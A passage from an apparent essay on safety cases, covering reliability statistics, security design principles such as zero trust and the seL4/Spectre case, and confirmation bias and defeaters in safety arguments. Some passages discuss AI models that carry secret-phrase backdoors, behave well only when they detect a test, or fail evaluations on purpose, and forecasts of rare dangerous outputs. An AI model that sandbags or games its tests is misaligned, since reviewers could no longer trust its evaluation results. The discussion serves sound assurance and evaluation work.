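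Conservatism of this kind can greatly increase the testing required. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider the claim that software has a 99 per cent chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor who starts with a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely needs 4,602 clean demands to support it. If she asserts only a few facts about that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, she may need 46,861. They also stress that what counts as conservative depends on the claim. The worst prior for the next demand is generally not the worst for the next 1,000, so a cautious figure calculated for one purpose may be too optimistic for another.

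Others object to deliberate pessimism altogether. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on estimating the probability of events that have not yet happened, warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in later decisions, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". For example, if none of the first 30 patients to have a new operation died, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10 per cent for its death rate. A hospital that compared this limit with an older operation's well-established death rate of 2 per cent would treat the new operation as five times as dangerous, even though it has caused no deaths.

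*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that companies apply the rule of three on drug labels to side effects first found after a drug went on sale, and that this may make them look more common than they are.

This objection is strong when the reviewer is choosing between two risks, as in the hospital, because pessimism about only one distorts the comparison. It is weaker when she is deciding whether a system meets a fixed limit. Even then, if she has already lowered the threshold because a catastrophe would be so harmful, she should not also inflate the probability without saying so, since that would count her caution twice.

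### Swapping the null hypothesis

Reviewers who avoid priors still need a presumption. In classical statistics, this is the null hypothesis, which they retain unless the data would be surprising if it were true. "Surprising" usually means having a probability below 5 per cent.

Suppose a rule allows a system to fail at most once in 1,000 uses, and a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure. A reviewer whose null hypothesis is that the system meets the limit has no evidence against it, so she approves the system. A reviewer whose null hypothesis is that the system does not meet the limit calculates that a system exactly at the limit would pass all 1,000 tests 37 per cent of the time. This is too often to reject her null hypothesis, so she refuses the system. To approve it, she would need about 3,000 tests without a failure, as the rule of three predicts.

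With 3,000 tests, the two rules agree about very good and very bad results and disagree about everything in between:

| Failures in 3,000 tests | Null hypothesis: the system meets the limit | Null hypothesis: the system does not meet the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pass | Pass |
| 1 to 6 | Pass | Refuse |
| 7 or more | Refuse | Refuse |

The first reviewer passes a system that fails six times in 3,000 uses, twice the permitted rate, because a system exactly at the limit would fail at least that often in about 8 per cent of such tests. Butler and Finelli describe the two possible errors as rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. The choice of null hypothesis determines which error the reviewer holds to 5 per cent, and the other can be far more frequent. Under the second rule, a system that fails on average once in 3,000 uses, a third of the permitted rate, would still be refused 63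 per cent of the time.

The choice also affects how much testing a developer wants to do. Under the first null hypothesis, which presumes safety, a short test favours the developer. With only 100 tests, it takes two failures to refuse a system, so a system with ten times the permitted failure rate would pass almost three times in four. Under the second, which presumes vulnerability, no system can pass with only 100 tests. A regulator that presumes safety therefore has to set a minimum number of tests or run its own, while one that presumes vulnerability can let the developer decide how many more to run.

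### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

The calculations so far have used a single rate for all failures. A safety case also has to deal with kinds of failure it does not list. The international standard ISO 21448 does this for cars with automated driving functions, covering dangers that arise even when no part has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still mistake the white side of a lorry for bright sky.

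The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to danger. The most troublesome area is the unknown and unsafe (called unknown and hazardous in the 2022 edition). Engineers can redesign the car for a known danger, but they have to find an unknown one first, for instance through long road trials, randomised simulations and reports from cars already in use. Under the standard, some unknown dangers may remain, but the manufacturer must show that the risk from them is acceptably low, even if the car handles every known scenario safely.

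Estimating that remaining risk sounds impossible, but a method from wartime codebreaking can help. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Testers run a system many times at random, sort the failures by type, and count the types that have appeared exactly once. If 12 types appeared once each in 10,000 trials, the estimated chance that the next trial shows a new type is

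12/10,000 = 0.12 per cent.

Of the 10,000 trials, 12 showed a type of failure that no other trial did, so each of those 12 would have been new to testers who had seen only the other 9,999. If the next trial is drawn in the same way as the earlier ones, the probability that it shows a new type of failure should be about 12 in 10,000.

The number of failures does not show how complete the list of known failure types is. If a driving system fails 100 times in 10,000 trials, always in one of three familiar ways, the Good–Turing estimate for a new type is zero. A system that fails only 12 times, each time in a different way, has a better record, but the list of its known failure types is less complete. A reviewer can use the estimate to check a developer's claim to have found nearly all the ways its system fails.

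The estimate therefore gives some information about R_U, the risk from unlisted failures, but it measures how often new types will appear, not how much harm they will do. The count of 12 could easily have been 7 or 18 by chance. If a system has no failures, the estimate is zero, and the rule of three gives a more realistic upper limit of 0.03 per cent for failures of every type, old or new. Neither figure can show that a catastrophe will happen no more than once in ten million years.

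Some software faults are too rare to show up in any such count. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. One such fault hardly matters, but thousands together may cause failures at a low, steady rate, nearly all of a type that nobody has seen before.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

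Developers often test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, and users then send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to address this gap by getting more information from each test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses today might produce a dangerous answer on the thousandth attempt. They measured the probability of a dangerous answer to each query, not just whether one appeared, so a test set that produced no failures can still reveal queries with a relatively high probability of one.

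The method extrapolates how much worse the worst queries get as the number of queries grows. If, among 1,000 queries, the worst 1 per cent each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the bad answer and the worst 0.1 per cent have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to shrink by about the same proportion each time the share of queries gets ten times smaller. Two more steps would bring it to about 2.7 and then 1.8, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have about a 1-in-60 chance of producing the answer. In practice, they fitted a line to the ten worst queries in the test set. The mathematics comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

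They tried this on Anthropic models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72 per cent were that close. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

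A factor of ten is a wide margin, but from the rule of three one could conclude only that fewer than one query in 300 would fail. Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk can be high even when the risk from each query is low. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing the bad answer, there is a 63 per cent chance that it will appear at least once.

Most of these results concern the probability of one particular sentence, such as a specific recipe for chlorine gas, because calculating that takes little computation. A smaller experiment sampled complete answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted three times in four whether the worst query would elicit the instructions more than half the time. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in queries, because they needed to check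 their forecasts. They expect the trend to continue into the billions of queries, but have not shown that it does.

Littlewood and Strigini argued that software lacks the continuity that lets a bridge builder test with a heavier load than the bridge will carry. Jones and colleagues made progress on that problem by finding a quantity in language models that does change fairly smoothly. But if someone had trained a model to misbehave only when a query contained a secret phrase, its responses to all other queries might look harmless, leaving no trend to extrapolate. The method also needs a description of the behaviour to look for, so it can forecast rare cases of a failure already described but cannot identify new kinds of failure.

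### When tests stop resembling use

Every method described here assumes that the tests are a fair sample of later use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Suppose that 1 per cent of real uses come from a setting that the testers left out, and that the system always fails there. It will then fail in at least 1 per cent of uses, ten times the limit calculated from 3,000 clean tests, and running more of the same tests would not reveal this. Jones and colleagues likewise assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same source. An adversary deliberately breaks that assumption by choosing inputs that cause failures.

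The tests may also be too similar to each other. A developer that words each of 30 questions in 100 ways can report 3,000 tests. But if the model tends to treat all versions of a question alike, the evidence is closer to what 30 tests would provide, and the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 10 per cent than to 0.1 per cent. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

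Littlewood and Strigini warn that repairing a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new one may be. When a test reveals a fault, the natural response is to repair it and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad use a more cautious rule, taken from earlier work by Littlewood and David Wright, which still counts the failure and assumes that the repair achieved nothing. Under the simpler of their two priors, one failure then raises the total number of demands needed from 4,602 to 9,229. Even this rule assumes that the repair did no harm. Retraining a language model to remove one bad behaviour may alter many others, so earlier test results may not apply to the retrained model.

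Test results are hardest to interpret when a system behaves differently because it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only then. An AI model might similarly detect tests from the style of the questions, without anyone having intended it. If it can distinguish 90 per cent of 3,000 tests from real use, and behaves well whenever it can, only 300 of the tests provide information about its ordinary behaviour. The upper limit on its failure rate then rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, although the test report looks the same. If it can distinguish all the tests from real use, a clean run gives the reviewer no reason to change her presumption, because a safe model and a dangerous one would both have passed.

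## Why security engineers assume a flaw exists

Passing tests is weak evidence that a system is secure, because attackers look for inputs that the testers left out. Security engineers have had to plan for attackers since the 1960s, when strangers began to share computers, and they base many of their design rules on the assumption that something is wrong or soon will be.

### Refusing by default

Multics, a computer system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, served many people at once and had to keep them out of each other's files. Every file had a list of the users who could open it, and Multics refused everyone else. This follows the first of five design principles in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974), which is to base protection on permission rather than exclusion. Engineers now call this principle fail-safe defaults.

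One of his reasons was that the designers of a large system will overlook some files. Those files stay closed if the system opens only what someone has permitted, but are open to everyone if it closes only what someone has excluded.

He also noticed that users tend to report mistakes in a list of permitted users but not mistakes in a list of excluded users. Suppose that Jones should be able to read a file and Smith should not. If a clerk misspells Jones's name on a list of permitted users, Jones can't open the file, so he complains and the clerk corrects the list. If the clerk misspells Smith's name on a list of excluded users, Smith can still open the file and has no reason to complain, so the mistake may last for years. Multics would not have detected the misspelling either. An early version warned users who entered a name without an account, but the designers removed the warning because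 anyone could use it to find out who had an account.

Even Multics did not follow the principle everywhere. A user could open a file to everyone in a project except one person. In a footnote, Saltzer concedes that this violates the principle but defends it as less clumsy than listing every other member. In a project of 50 people, listing them would take 49 entries instead of two.

The argument about mistakes depends only on which errors people will notice and correct, not on how likely an intruder is or how much harm he would do. But it assumes that someone can recognise a wrong refusal. Jones can prove that he was wrongly refused by showing that he works on the project. When a regulator refuses a machine, however, the manufacturer will complain whether the machine is safe or dangerous, so the regulator may not know whether the refusal was wrong.

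Refusing access isn't always the safe way to fail. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which people inside can use in an emergency but outsiders cannot use to get in. A door locked from both sides would stop thieves better, but it would trap customers in a fire. The designer has to choose a default for each side by asking which mistake is worse there.

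### Assuming the intruder is already inside

Another of Saltzer's principles is that the design should not be secret. Engineers should presume that an attacker knows how the system works, and rely only on secrets that are easier to protect, such as passwords. Outside reviewers can then examine the design without making the system less secure.

Later engineers went further. In a "zero trust" design, they assume that an attacker is already inside the company's network, and they trust that network no more than anyone else's. Many companies instead protect their networks mainly at the edge, so a device outside has to pass a check but a device in the office can reach almost everything. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the American standards agency NIST, that an attacker who gets past the edge can then move around unhindered. The idea of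 zero trust is older than the name, which John Kindervag coined at the research firm Forrester. The American Department of Defense had worked on a similar scheme called "black core", and in 2004 a group called the Jericho Forum publicised the case against trusting a device because of where it is.

Suppose a payroll clerk opens an infected attachment and an attacker takes over her laptop. If the company trusts any device in the building, the attacker can try all 200 company servers. Under zero trust, the company checks the user and the condition of the device on each request, and the clerk's account can reach only the three servers she needs for payroll. The attacker may still do damage on those three, but he has to find another way into the rest.

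A company can use zero trust without believing that an intruder is present now. If an attacker ever takes over the clerk's account, the limits on that account still apply, even if the attacker used a route that nobody had listed. In the terms used earlier, zero trust mainly lowers H, the harm from a flaw, rather than p, the probability that there is one.

The software that checks the requests can have flaws too, and Rose and colleagues list subversion of its decisions as a threat to such a design. They also expect most organisations to combine zero trust with protection at the network's edge and to change over gradually. For *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2025), a practical guide, NIST worked with 24 vendors to demonstrate complete systems. Those demonstrations establish that companies can build zero trust networks, but not how much the networks reduce losses.

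### Why nobody can guarantee that software is secure

Under zero trust, engineers presume a breach somewhere on the network. In *Guarantees in Security*, Böhme (2024) claims more generally that we must assume any sufficiently large software system contains flaws that an attacker can exploit. At a hacking contest in 2024, one man, Manfred Paul, broke the security of Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. He succeeded against Chrome even though it had about 3.5 billion users and Google has its own team of specialists who search for such flaws.

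Böhme identifies nine obstacles to a guarantee. The first two are that engineers may not know every property a secure system needs, and may not precisely define the ones they do know. For example, Google released a tool for cropping pictures on Android phones in 2018. In 2023, researchers found that the tool marked the unwanted part as cropped but left its data in the file. Someone who had cropped a credit card number out of a picture might still have sent the number. The missing requirement, that cropping should delete what it removes, was easy to state once the researchers had found the problem.

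Four more obstacles arise when engineers check a system for flaws. Engineers reason about a model of the system, and an attacker can exploit any difference between the model and the machine. Researchers identified nine assumptions behind the security proofs for two designs that protect programs on small chips, and they found an attack through every one. A sound design may also be implemented incorrectly. A programming error in the most widely used implementation of SHA-3, a well-regarded method for computing digital fingerprints of files, allowed attackers to run their own code. Testing covers only some of the ways a program can run. Finally, mathematicians have proved that for any interesting question about what programs do, no general procedure gives the right answer for every program.

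The other three reasons are social. Engineers must trust compilers, chips and colleagues, and checking any of them means trusting something else. Security also competes with customers' desire for low prices and vendors' desire to release products quickly. Finally, a system may look secure only because nobody has had a reason to attack it, so a little-used program with no known flaws may be much less secure than a popular one with a long list of repaired flaws.

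### A proof that did not include time

One of Böhme's examples is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. By his account, it had 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. In 2013 its developers proved that it preserved confidentiality, meaning no program could obtain information that the security policy denied it. About four years later, he writes, an attack called Spectre violated that guarantee.

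Spectre exploits a shortcut that makes processors faster. In outline, it works like this:

1. A program checks whether a request is allowed before it reads a piece of data.
2. The check takes time, so the processor guesses that the request will pass and carries on with the work.
3. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work has already moved some data into the processor's fast memory.
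4. The attacker measures how long later operations take. Data in the fast memory arrives sooner, and from these small differences he works out the secret.

None of this requires a mistake in the proof. The developers proved a property of a mathematical description of the kernel, and Böhme points out that their definition of confidentiality did not cover how long operations take. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, illustrate this limit with geometry. Euclid proved that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. But if you walk from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round it, and back to the Pole, you walk a triangle with three right angles. Euclid's proof is still valid, but it applies only to flat surfaces, and you can find out whether you are on one only by observation.

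According to Böhme, seL4 now also needs a "constant-time" property, which means that running time must not depend on secrets. This property is hard to state precisely. A rule that stops processors from guessing ahead based on secrets would block Spectre, but a related attack called Meltdown requires a different rule, and future processors will have new shortcuts. A developer who wanted the full guarantee back would have to define rules to cover all of them.

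Cryptographers had published timing attacks in the 1990s, so Böhme is only partly right to present this as a property that nobody knew to require. The new discovery was that a processor's discarded guesses could leak secrets through timing. This is hardly more comforting for a reviewer, since a very careful proof did not cover a known kind of leak.

Böhme himself counts seL4 among the most secure systems ever built, because the proof effort removed many errors and ruled out large classes of attack. An engineer can presume that seL4 has a flaw and still choose it over a system without a proof.

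### From a missing guarantee to a probable flaw

These obstacles explain why nobody can guarantee that a system is free of flaws, but they don't show that it has one. To conclude that a flaw probably exists, we also need some idea of how often programmers make exploitable mistakes.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each 1,000 lines of code have a 5 per cent chance of containing an exploitable flaw, independently of the rest. A program of *k* thousand lines then has at least one flaw with probability

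1 − 0.95ᵏ.

At this rate, the chance of at least one flaw is about 36 per cent for 8,700 lines and over 99 per cent for 100,000. A web browser has millions of lines, so the presumption of a flaw is also very likely to be correct, and a reviewer doesn't need to justify it by the consequences of a mistake. She does need that justification for a program as small as seL4, especially if a proof has lowered the odds further. Böhme gives no such rate and doesn't say how large "sufficiently large" is.

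For AI models, the evidence comes from attempts to get past their safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that official testers had found vulnerabilities in every system they had tested. However, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of four leading models withstood every attack the research organisation ran.

### A claim that no observation can refute

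If a programmer objects that her large program has no flaws, Böhme can answer that nobody has found them yet. No test result would prove him wrong. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, regards this immunity as a serious weakness in much security advice. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, considers statements of the form "if you don't do X, you are not secure", where X might be changing your password every month. His argument runs as follows:

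1. A successful attack shows that a system was insecure. No observation shows that a system is secure, because security means that certain things will not happen in the future, and the future is never over.
2. The claim that X is necessary for security means that every secure system has X. To refute it, someone would have to produce a secure system without X.
3. By the first step, nobody can ever observe that a system is secure. So nobody can produce the counterexample, and the claim is safe from refutation whether or not it is true.
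4. New attacks, or even imagined ones, can therefore add a measure to the list of things everyone must do. No observation can take one off, so the list only grows.

The claim is that every secure system has the measure. Refuting it would require finding a secure system without the measure, but nobody can observe that a system is secure.

The opposite kind of claim, that a measure is enough to keep a system secure, has no such protection. One successful attack refutes it.

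| Claim about a measure X | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| X is enough to prevent break-ins | One break-in at a system with X |
| X is necessary for security | None |
| X improves security | None, unless someone states when it should matter |
| When C happens, systems with X suffer fewer break-ins | Equal numbers of break-ins when C happens |

Herley examines several ways around the problem. One is to define security as meeting a goal, such as having a password of more than six characters. Anyone can check whether a password meets the goal, but it doesn't follow that people with longer passwords suffer fewer break-ins. Herley says he had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

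Formal proofs do not help, in the seL4 case or more generally, because they start from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. A successful attack will reveal a mistake if engineers wrongly assumed that the attacker couldn't do something. But if they wrongly assume that he can, for example that he will obtain the file of scrambled passwords, they may defend against an attack that never comes and believe their defense prevented it.

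A more modest claim is that a measure X improves security without being necessary. Even if people with and without X are harmed equally often, its supporters can reply that lifeboats also make no difference to passengers until the ship sinks. They can also say that attackers have not yet found the weakness or have an easier way in, or that the attack is too rare for the difference to show. Each reply is reasonable, but together they can explain away any result.

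### One hundred passwords

Rules that accumulate in this way can become impossible to follow. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a theft at one site from exposing the others. If we treat it as necessary, someone with 100 accounts needs 100 different passwords. If each password is 40 random bits, one of about a trillion possibilities, Herley, citing earlier work with two colleagues, reports that the user must remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of pi.

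The passwords themselves account for 100 × 40 = 4,000 bits. The user also has to remember which password belongs to which account. There are 100! ways of matching them (100 × 99 × 98 and so on), and

log₂(100!) ≈ 525.

A program that stores the passwords would do the remembering, but it would also give thieves a single store worth stealing.

Users who can't follow every rule have to choose among them, but rules that can't be refuted aren't ranked by importance. Users can't tell from them, for example, whether it is worse to write passwords down or never to change them. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts varied greatly in how much importance they gave to different advice for ordinary users. He thinks that most users ignore a long list of advice in no particular order.

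### Stating when a defence should matter

Herley's remedy is to name the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. For lifeboats, the condition is that the ship sinks. For unique passwords, it might be that thieves have stolen the user's password from another site. Among these users, those who reused the stolen password should lose more accounts than those who did not. If both groups lose accounts equally often, the claim that unique passwords protect users under this condition is false.

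The condition has to be precise. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because whenever nothing happens, someone can say that the attacker was not motivated enough.

A good condition also reduces the amount of data the comparison needs. Suppose an attack normally hits one user in a million each year. By the rule of three, showing that a defence had lowered that rate would take about 3 million user-years without a victim, even if the defence were perfect. But if 5 per cent of people with passwords stolen elsewhere would normally lose an account, observing about 60 such people without a loss would be enough to show a reduction.

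When the outcome could be catastrophic, engineers can sometimes stage the condition instead of waiting for it to occur. A company could give a hired tester the payroll clerk's account and count the servers she reaches, first with the internal checks switched off and then with them on. If the numbers are the same, the checks do nothing against that kind of intruder. The exercise would not show how often intruders obtain a clerk's account, or what a more skilful tester would have done.

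### Choosing defences and knowing when to stop

The presumption of vulnerability is still defensible as a design rule despite Herley's criticism, because a rule is not a prediction. A company that limits its clerk to three servers accepts a known drawback to reduce the damage from attacks it may not be able to list, and it can do so without claiming that it would otherwise suffer a break-in.

People misuse the presumption when they offer it as evidence for a particular defence. A salesman may say that a company needs his monitoring software because it should assume an intruder is already inside. But the company should still assume this after buying the software, so the assumption cannot show that the software helped or that it was the best use of the money.

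To make that comparison, the company has to estimate probabilities, at least roughly. If internal checks cost $100,000 a year and would save $2 million if a break-in occurred, they are worth buying when the yearly chance of a break-in is above 5 per cent. A company that took "assume a breach" literally would put that chance at 100 per cent and be willing to pay up to $2 million a year for the same checks. The presumption is useful for deciding what the design should withstand, but it is a poor estimate of probability for budgeting.

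The waste from a useless security measure also depends on whom it affects and how often. Herley points out that much of the cost of a formal proof is upfront, which limits the waste if the proof turns out to be unnecessary. An unnecessary password rule takes a little of every user's time for as long as it is in force.

Presuming that a flaw exists also doesn't show whether security is improving. For several years, according to Böhme, hackers needed no more than a few weeks to break Apple's restrictions on each new iPhone. In 2022 two researchers who had presented such an attack told an audience that it was already too late for newcomers to learn how to do this work. A flaw that would once have been enough to break the restrictions was now only a starting point. An engineer who presumed throughout that the iPhone had a flaw would have been right each year but would have missed this improvement.

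Böhme proposes improving defences through their failures. Engineers look for an attack that works despite a defence, repair both the software and the defence that missed it, and start looking again. This would have added timing to the requirements for seL4 once Spectre appeared. But in his version for formal proofs, a successful attack typically leads engineers to add a required property or drop an assumption, and both make the next proof harder. The procedure has no step for discarding useless requirements, so it does not solve Herley's problem of accumulating requirements. It ends when nobody can find another attack, even though a more thorough search might find one.

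Many companies reward outsiders who report flaws, and Böhme treats the size of an unclaimed reward as a sign of how secure the system is. If a company offers $100,000 and nobody claims it, finding a flaw probably costs skilled people more than that. If an attacker could gain only $10,000 from a break-in, the company has a good reason to stop adding defences. The inference fails if few people have heard of the offer, or if someone else pays more. Brokers have offered $2.5–3 million for a set of flaws that gives lasting control of a phone. The inference also fails for attackers who don't expect to make a profit, such as governments and terrorists.

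For the most dangerous systems, a reviewer therefore has to set the stopping point herself, as a limit on the harm she will accept. She can ask the developer to assume that an attacker has got past a particular safeguard and to provide evidence that the remaining safeguards keep the damage below that limit. A developer can fail this test, but can pass it without proving that the system has no flaws.

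## How a safety case can argue against itself

A developer that has to argue that its system is safe will look mainly for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes this her main objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She blames confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for a conclusion one already has and to interpret the rest in its favour. Engineers already try to build safe systems and to convince themselves that they have succeeded. An analyst who also sets out to prove that the system is safe will mostly repeat their reasoning, so Leveson wants analysts to try to show that it is unsafe.

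Leveson gives an example in her slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*. Analysts with no stake in a new American missile defence system looked for ways it could launch a missile by accident. They found so many that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios every component worked as intended, but the software had no instruction for some situation, or events happened in an order nobody had planned for. Leveson developed the technique the analysts used, so this is an advocate's account, but the delay suggests the system's owners took the findings seriously.

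In the mailing-list thread *The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) adds that reviewers suffer from the same bias as writers. She prefers rules that prescribe a procedure, because a company that must follow one does not choose which evidence to show the regulator. But an engineer following a procedure for listing hazards can still stop looking too early. In another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an engineer reported seeing no systematic bias among the assessors he worked with. He knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases.

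Writers of safety cases sometimes reach the opposite conclusion from the one they wanted. After the Waterfall rail accident in Australia, an inquiry recommended an emergency door release for passenger trains. One writer set out to argue that such a device made a train safer, but found that it increased the overall risk. Few regulators would want to rely on such candour. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. Defenders of the method have therefore tried to make the search for objections part of the safety case.

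### Drawing the argument

Drawing the argument as a diagram makes it easier to say exactly what a doubt is about. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard developed the two main notations. In goal structuring notation, each claim is a "goal". A "strategy" explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, and the smallest goals rest on "solutions", which are items of evidence. Other boxes give the context and the assumptions. The second notation, claims-arguments-evidence, has one kind of box for each word in its name. The argument about the factory press would look much the same in either.

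A diagram can also reveal a missing step. Feakins and colleagues criticise a sketch of an AI safety case in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Someone would have to explain why test results justify a claim as strong as "no risk", and a reviewer could then challenge that explanation.

### One claim and five doubts

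A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, or the step that leads to it. In an eliminative argument, the developer lists the defeaters and tries to eliminate them. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as the absence of doubt, so it grows as the developer eliminates reasons for doubt. John Goodenough worked out the method with Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein at Carnegie Mellon University. They distinguish three kinds of defeater:

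- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim might be false even if the evidence is sound.

Suppose a developer claims that its AI model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help. Its evidence is that the model failed at all 50 practice break-ins. After one round of doubt, the record might look like this:

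| Defeater | Kind | Developer's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user reports that the model broke into a real network | Rebutting | Logs show that the user supplied the decisive step | Eliminated |
| The practice networks may have been impossible to break into | Undermining | Human experts broke into all 50 | Eliminated |
| The testers may have given the model poor tools | Undermining | A second team spent a month improving the tools, and the model still failed | Eliminated |
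| The model may have failed on purpose | Undermining | Extra training on similar tasks did not raise its score | Open |
| A model that fails 50 times may succeed later | Undercutting | None yet | Open |

The answers can have defeaters too. For example, if the human experts had a map of each network and the model did not, the experts' success does not show that the model had a fair test, so the second doubt is unanswered again.

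The developer has to change the argument to answer the last doubt. A model that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts would fail all 50 tests about 60 per cent of the time, and an attacker who made 300 attempts with it would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. By the rule of three, the developer can claim only that the model succeeds in less than about 6 per cent of attempts. That may be enough if something limits the number of attempts, so the developer adds a premise that its monitoring will catch anyone who keeps trying. Then a critic points out that an attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts, which starts a second round of doubts and revisions.

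Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein express confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified, here three out of five. This is not a 60 per cent probability that the claim is true. The measure also penalises a team for identifying doubts it can't answer. A sixth unanswered doubt would lower the score to three out of six, while a team that searched less and listed only the three eliminated doubts would have a perfect score. The count means little unless the reviewer also knows how hard the team searched and how much each open doubt matters.

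### When a doubt may stay open

Most developers can't eliminate every doubt, so they need a rule for handling those that remain. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) aim for what they call indefeasible confidence, which roughly means that the search for doubts has been so thorough that no credible new information would overturn the decision. Their method, Assurance 2.0, works toward this by assessing whether the conclusion follows from the premises, how probable the premises are, how well the case withstands challenge, and what risks remain.

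In an earlier report, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some defeaters cannot be resolved. The developer may leave a defeater unresolved if its risk is acceptable or unavoidable, but must decide this deliberately and record the decision in the safety case. "Unavoidable" is the weaker justification, because a developer may be unable to find out whether its model failed the tests on purpose but can still choose not to release it.

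Whether a risk is acceptable depends on what happens if the doubt proves correct. Suppose the reviewer gives a 1 per cent chance that the model hid a dangerous ability. If releasing a flawed system is 500 times as bad as withholding a sound one, as assumed earlier, she should withhold the model when the chance of a flaw is above about 0.2 per cent, so a 1 per cent chance is too high. If other safeguards would prevent nine-tenths of the harm, the ratio falls to 50 and the threshold rises to about 2 per cent. She can then accept the 1 per cent chance, although nobody has learned anything more about the model.

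### How small doubts add up

Each doubt may be small enough to accept on its own, but a safety case usually needs many premises to be true at once. If ten premises are independent and the developer is 95 per cent confident in each, its confidence that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Premises in a real safety case are seldom independent. Two of them may depend on the same test, for instance, so that if one is false the other probably is too. Without any assumption about how the premises are related, the chance that at least one is false can't be more than the sum of the separate chances. The guaranteed minimum is therefore

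1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50.

Being 95 per cent confident in each of ten premises can mean anything from 50 to 95 per cent confidence that all ten are true. The figure is 50 per cent if no two premises are ever false together, because each then adds its full 5 per cent to the chance that at least one is false. It is 95 per cent if the premises are all true or all false together.

These figures give the probability that every premise is true, not the probability that the system is safe. A press may be safe even if its safety case contains a mistake. But under a presumption of vulnerability, a false premise leaves the manufacturer without the proof it must provide, and the regulator should refuse the press until someone corrects the argument, whereas under a presumption of safety the same mistake would not be enough to stop it.

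If a safety case depends on ten independent premises, a developer needs about 99.5 per cent confidence in each to be 95 per cent confident in all of them. Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, met this problem when they applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, where the claims were independent and all had to be true. They suspect that developers would find it very hard to be this confident in the lowest-level claims, especially claims about the future, and harder still across a whole safety case.

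They suggest that an argument with several lines of support might do better. Suppose either of two lines would be enough to establish a claim, and the developer is 90 per cent confident in each. If the lines are independent, the developer can be 99 per cent confident that at least one is sound. But if half of the doubt about each line comes from a shared assumption, such as that the model did not fail its tests on purpose, that confidence drops to about 95 per cent, because both lines fail if the assumption is false.

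### Attempts to calculate confidence

Researchers have proposed many ways to express confidence in a whole safety case as a single number. Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), and a journal article followed in 2017. Five techniques used Bayesian networks, in which an analyst supplies probabilities for the lowest claims and rules for combining them, and software calculates the rest. Six used related theories that separate disbelief from lack of evidence, whereas a probability of 50 per cent can mean either that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. The last used weighted averages.

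Graydon and Holloway first reproduced each proposal's own example where they could, then looked for a variation that gave an implausible answer. They found one for nine of the 12 techniques. The other three did not pass the test either, because two had no worked example that they could reproduce and the third had an unsuitable one.

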